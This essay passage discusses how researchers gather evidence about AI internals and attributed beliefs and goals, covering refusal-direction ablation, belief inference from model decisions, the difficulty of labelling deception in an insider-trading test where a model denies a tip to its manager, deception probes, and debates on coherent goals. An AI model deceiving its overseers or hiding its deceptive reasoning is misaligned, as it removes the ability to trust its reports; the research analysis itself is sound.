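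Evidence for a hypothesis doesn't have to be in the same vocabulary as the hypothesis. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes experiments that recorded and replaced activations to test whether a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single "direction", meaning a particular pattern across many activations. With that pattern removed, five models that had refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests refused at most 1.4 per cent. Adding such a pattern made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. The claim is about refusal, which the whole model does, and activations are only where the researchers looked for its cause.

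If the critics mean that low-level evidence can't bear on claims about minds, this answers them, but it doesn't address their complaint that researchers lack good claims to test. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic method for choosing which procedures to look for in a network. Researchers have to think of candidates themselves, and a hypothesis about refusal is much easier to state than one about the beliefs and goals people attribute to AI systems.

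### What complete access changes

With complete access to a network, researchers can answer some questions that behaviour could never settle. He and colleagues constructed two networks that, at the delay when the output appears, give the same distribution of outputs for the same inputs. In one, signals loop back among the units, while in the other they pass along a chain. No amount of behavioural evidence of this kind can distinguish the two networks, but recording one internal unit tells them apart at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also proved that leaving one unit unrecorded can hide large differences in how a network is organized, however long the experiment lasts. Neuroscientists almost always have this problem, which researchers with full access to an artificial network avoid.

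Even with full access, researchers can test only a sample of a language model's possible inputs. When He and colleagues used the usual method to estimate a circuit's accuracy from 100 sentences, they accepted slightly false claims 38 per cent of the time. They could test more sentences, but more data do not help with the harder problem of knowing which intervention would distinguish a posit from its rivals.

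In another experiment that illustrates the difficulty, Yavuz asked a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and found 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded and new questions. It would have been easy to conclude that these neurons carry the model's knowledge of capitals.

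Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model evidently worked only with activations near that level, but they carried no detectable information about any particular city. Setting them to zero could not have revealed this, because it would impair the model's answers whether the neurons carried the name of a capital or a constant signal. Only a replacement from another question can distinguish these two hypotheses, and a researcher would have no reason to try it without first supposing that the neurons carry something that differs between Paris and Stockholm.

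## Beliefs, goals and preferences attributed to AI systems

Beliefs and goals are harder to look for in a neural network than the name of a capital city, because people disagree about what would count as finding a belief or a goal. Some philosophers think a belief has to be a particular kind of internal state. *Interpretationists* think that a system has certain beliefs and desires if, and only if, we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Behavioural evidence could therefore settle whether a language model has beliefs if interpretationists are right, but on the first view it might show only that the model acts as if it had them.

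### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well beliefs predict what language models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is the werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

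Each model answered sixteen separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient's having the disease. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and twelve of these specified what was at stake. Suppose the disease has probability p, and missing a case is r times as bad as an unnecessary test. Not testing then has an average cost of pr, and testing has an average cost of 1 − p, so it is better to test if

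pr > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(r + 1)

If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one third. Some prompts described these costs, some offered a bet with the same threshold, and some just stated the threshold.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, z, could account for all sixteen answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they fitted the equation

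logit(probability of "yes") = a + b × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z))

The constants a and b can differ between questions, but b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if b is 2 and a is 1.39, the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when z is one third. It says "yes" 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 20 per cent of the time when z is 0.2.

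To test these equations, Smolin and Wilder calculated z for new cases from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also calculated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder could also predict the best models' decisions about one kind of stakes in one area from equations fitted only to other kinds of stakes in the other two areas.

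These results are evidence against the idea that a capable model's answers depend mostly on the wording of the question. That idea fits the weaker models better, since they often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

But a spreadsheet could pass the same test with a formula for the risk of kidney disease and a rule that compares the risk with the threshold, and few people would say that it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They claim only that belief is a useful idea for predicting what models do, and leave open whether it requires a particular kind of internal state. Used in this way, z is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable, a shorthand for how the answers are related. Someone who says that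 a model recommended a test *because* it believed the patient was ill is also making a claim about what caused the recommendation.

The results give some support to that further claim, since something must make sixteen separate answers agree, but it is less clear where that something is. In another experiment, two of the models wrote out their reasoning about each case five separate times, giving probabilities after each. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. So one network can arrive at different opinions about the same patient, and the belief may belong more to a particular conversation than to the network.

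### Different explanations of one denial

Smolin and Wilder could infer beliefs partly because their prompts told the models what to aim for. If we know neither a model's beliefs nor its goals, we can often change our account of both without changing what we predict. The rule for testing a patient can also be written as

p/(1 − p) × r > 1

If we double the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), in every case and halve r, every decision stays the same. So a model that gives the disease a probability of one third and treats a missed case as three times as bad as an unnecessary test acts just like one that gives it a probability of one half and treats a missed case as one and a half times as bad. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by tying z to the probability that the model reported. That is reasonable for a model with no motive to misreport, but it won't help someone who wants to know whether a model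 is lying.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, discuss that harder case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They are interested in detecting *strategic deception*, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and to label these correctly they have to know what the model believes and wants. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate and infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but nobody has a comparable list of what language models want.

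In one test, a language model plays a trading assistant called Alpha, which receives an inside tip and can trade on it against company policy. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information. If the model says no, it may be trying to mislead the manager, or it may be writing the part of a dishonest trader without intending to deceive anyone. The denial may also be a learned reflex, like a dog's whining at the door to be let out, that involves no idea of what the manager thinks.

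The prompt might also have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that Gemini had probably changed its belief about what it was, in which case its answers were not lies.

Role-play seemed a better explanation in other tests. In a scenario from MASK, a published set of honesty tests, Gemini played a guard who assures the President that some secret documents are safe. It wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the guard's posture and voice. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until asked, so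 this guess is uncertain evidence of what Gemini was doing before.

More behavioural evidence can rule out some explanations. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, the whining is probably a habit. Similarly, researchers could tell the model that the manager has already seen a record of the tip. A model trying to mislead the manager would then have little reason to deny the tip, whereas a reflexive denial might continue. But a good liar also keeps lying when questioned, so researchers then have to infer what the model believes from how it behaves in other contexts, where it may believe something else.

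Like interpretationists, Smith and colleagues think that a system has a belief to the extent that supposing so helps us predict what it does, and they do not demand low-level evidence before attributing one. They want evidence that distinguishes between candidate beliefs, but they doubt that it will always pick out a single one. If someone has left a keycard at home, for example, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom.

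### What a look inside could add

Evidence from inside the model would help to explain Alpha's denial only if the explanations led us to expect different things there. Suppose that researchers had already found patterns of activation that carry three pieces of information: whether there was a tip, whether the manager knows about it, and whether the scene is real or fictional. They could then check for the first pattern while the model denies the tip, and replace the other two with patterns from different prompts. Roughly, we should expect the following:

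| Test | Lie | Role-play | Reflex | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pattern for "there was a tip" present? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Swap in "the manager already knows" | Denial stops | Denial stops | Denial continues | Denial continues |
| Swap in "this scene is real" | Denial continues | Denial stops | Denial continues | Denial continues |

No single test would be enough. The second test cannot distinguish a lie from role-play, because a character in a story has the same reasons to lie as a real trader. The third test can distinguish them if a model that would lie to a fictional manager would be honest with a real one.

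The hard part is finding the patterns. Researchers often train a *probe*, a program that sorts activations into categories, on examples labelled honest or deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deception this way in 2025, and the trading scenario was one of their tests. According to Smith and colleagues, it is unclear whether the model in that scenario is deceiving anyone or only playing a part. If it is playing a part, a probe that gives the expected answer might be detecting role-play. The labels therefore have to come from undisputed cases, as in the brain recording that Chomsky imagined.

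Researchers can also try to give a model a belief of their choosing by writing documents as if a false claim were true and training the model on them. Smith and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, who found that this works only sometimes, and is more likely to fail if the claim is implausible. So researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, in the same way as for any other model.

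There might not be a common pattern to find. A chess program may often attack in a particular way without containing any representation of that kind of attack, because it chooses each move through a separate search of the possibilities. Deception could be a similar regularity in a model's behavior, in which case a failed search would not show that the model was honest. When Smith and colleagues wrote, there was an easier source of evidence, because models reliably wrote down their intention to deceive when reasoning through a complicated deception, but the researchers warned that future models might not.

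### A request for predictions

People also argue about the goals of AI systems that nobody has built, which offer no behaviour to observe and nothing to probe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that very capable AI could kill everyone, expects such systems to pursue goals coherently. In 2021 another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, pressed him for evidence in a written conversation that the two published.

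Yudkowsky's posit comes from expected utility theory. An agent that follows this theory gives each possible outcome a value, U, and chooses the plan with the highest

expected utility = Σ P(outcome, given the plan) × U(outcome)

One argument for the theory is that people can exploit agents who break its rules. Suppose someone with tea will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, a penny to swap the coffee for juice, and a penny to swap the juice for tea. After three swaps they have tea again and three fewer pennies. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it could solve many new problems would weigh outcomes and possibilities roughly according to the formula.

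Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had already made with the theory. He thought a theory as deep as Yudkowsky claimed this one was should produce surprising predictions, as the theory of evolution has. It seemed strange to him that the theory could support such strong claims about things nobody can check yet but lead to no new findings about things people can check. He agreed that fitting past data is important evidence. But people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits what they already know, and he thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this.

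Yudkowsky answered that the theory does make predictions, but that they seem too obvious to count. It predicts that people will want some things more than others and consider some things more likely than others. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but evolution explains why people don't enjoy rolling down hills instead. His main evidence was that natural selection shaped humans for life on the savanna, and humans went to the Moon. He saw no reason why humans would have come to plan towards outcomes unless strong selection for results tends to produce minds that do so.

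Yudkowsky also thought it would be a mistake to wait for better evidence. He argued that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem-solving, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person still has to work out which way is north but should not follow that guess as confidently as a detailed map. He said he would be far more certain if his theory had the record of thermodynamics.

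Bayes's theorem supports Yudkowsky on one point, since a likelihood ratio does not depend on whether we learned the evidence before or after we thought of the theory. But it is hard to estimate the likelihoods fairly when we already know what happened. An advance prediction makes a theorist commit to an estimate. Yudkowsky accepted this sort of reasoning in another conversation with Ngo. He said that the abilities of GPT-3, an early language model, were some evidence for a rival view, because one of that view's supporters seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about them.

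Yudkowsky's obvious predictions also do little to favour his theory over its more plausible rivals. People would want some things more than others even if their minds were collections of habits and drives with no consistent values. The Moon landing is better evidence, because it required planning far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. It supports the claim that selection can produce long-range planning, but it gives less support to the claim that a capable mind will pursue one coherent set of goals in everything it does, since the people who went to the Moon did not.

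It is hard to say what would count as evidence against positing coherent goals. Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honour leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky replied that unless honour helps the agent to reach some outcome, strong selection for other outcomes would not produce it. Ngo objected that evolution produced such principles in people, who often do not think of them as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said that this showed only that people don't fully understand their own goal-directed structure. He may be right, since an agent can pursue a goal without describing it as one. But if both taking the money and refusing it are compatible with coherent goals, neither choice is evidence of them until somebody specifies the goals.

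Ngo's position was also unclear. He described his alternative as a broad range of possibilities in which Yudkowsky was wrong, and Yudkowsky asked several times for something more specific. Without a stated rival, nobody can calculate how strongly the evidence favours the theory. Yudkowsky also complained that people demand detailed predictions selectively, and asked whether Ngo had demanded them from an essay Ngo had brought up on the pace of AI progress.

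Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky asked for low-level evidence. Ngo wanted discriminating evidence that nobody could have tailored the theory to fit. He also wanted the posit stated more clearly, and asked what a human's utility function would be defined over. Yudkowsky thought familiar facts about humans were already discriminating enough, and wanted a clearer account of the alternative.

In Smolin and Wilder's later results, the strongest model's decisions were the closest to those obtained by multiplying probabilities by stakes. This fits one part of Yudkowsky's prediction, but the prompts supplied the stakes, so it also fits a rival theory that capable models are simply better at following instructions. To support Yudkowsky's theory over this rival, researchers would need to find models that weigh outcomes consistently when nobody has told them what to value.

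### Mathematics without experiments

Some researchers try to work out the theory first. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends a field whose researchers study agents almost entirely through mathematics. People often ask him what experiments he plans to run, and he finds it hard to think how any could be relevant. He compares the question to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

Altair has several reasons for this. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, and he thinks building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. He believes existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he is studying, though he accepts that experiments on them are useful for other questions. He also thinks chemists needed a lot of data because matter could have obeyed many different laws. In his view, people already know the laws that govern AI systems, such as the mathematics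 of computation, but do not understand what follows from them.

Altair's best example is the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what a computing machine could do, and Altair doubts that Turing needed experiments. People also designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them on, and developed much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. Once they had a good definition of computation, they could prove results that hold for every machine that fits it, whatever the machine is made of. Altair hopes for a similar definition of an agent, but admits that researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects.

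In a long reply to Altair, an anonymous commenter argued that experiments are needed to show that the mathematics describes anything real. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar models with equally valid theorems do not. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to be true and forget the rest. Computation may also be unusual, because many ideas that seem just as clear still lack a neat definition. The commenter pointed out that researchers can already test theories of agency on humans, who are agents in some respects and not in others, and cheaply on current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, it is unclear why anyone should trust it about a future AI.

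Another commenter, aysja, defended working from theory by listing successes, including Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal", which made the posit of the gene more definite. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great theoretical successes may be worth many failures. The anonymous commenter replied that scientists accepted these theories only after experiments had confirmed and corrected them. This is a good objection to the view that theory is enough, but it does not show that every theorist should run experiments from the start.

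Two of Altair's other examples do not fully support his argument. He notes that cosmologists have a precise theory of the universe's origin although they cannot experiment on it, and that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and explosions mostly right. But cosmologists had observations that could distinguish between theories, such as measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe, and nuclear physicists had measured how nuclei behave. The examples show that people can sometimes do without a full-scale experiment, but not that they can do without evidence that distinguishes between theories.

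Altair mainly wants a clearer statement of the posit, and he is right that more data will not help much until somebody knows what to look for. The anonymous commenter wants evidence that the posit applies to real systems. So this dispute is not about low-level evidence either. The argument about tea, coffee and juice shows why both a clear statement and evidence are necessary. It proves that anyone with those preferences who accepts every swap will lose money, but it doesn't show whether a given AI system has stable preferences at all, or whether its choices change when someone rewords the offer. Smolin and Wilder's results for differently worded decisions are evidence on that last point.

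Altair could reply that such results concern systems that are not yet agents in his sense, and that a much more capable system might behave differently. If his theory implies nothing about present models, experiments on them can neither support nor undermine it. But he would then have to say which property those models lack, so that researchers could recognize it in a later model.
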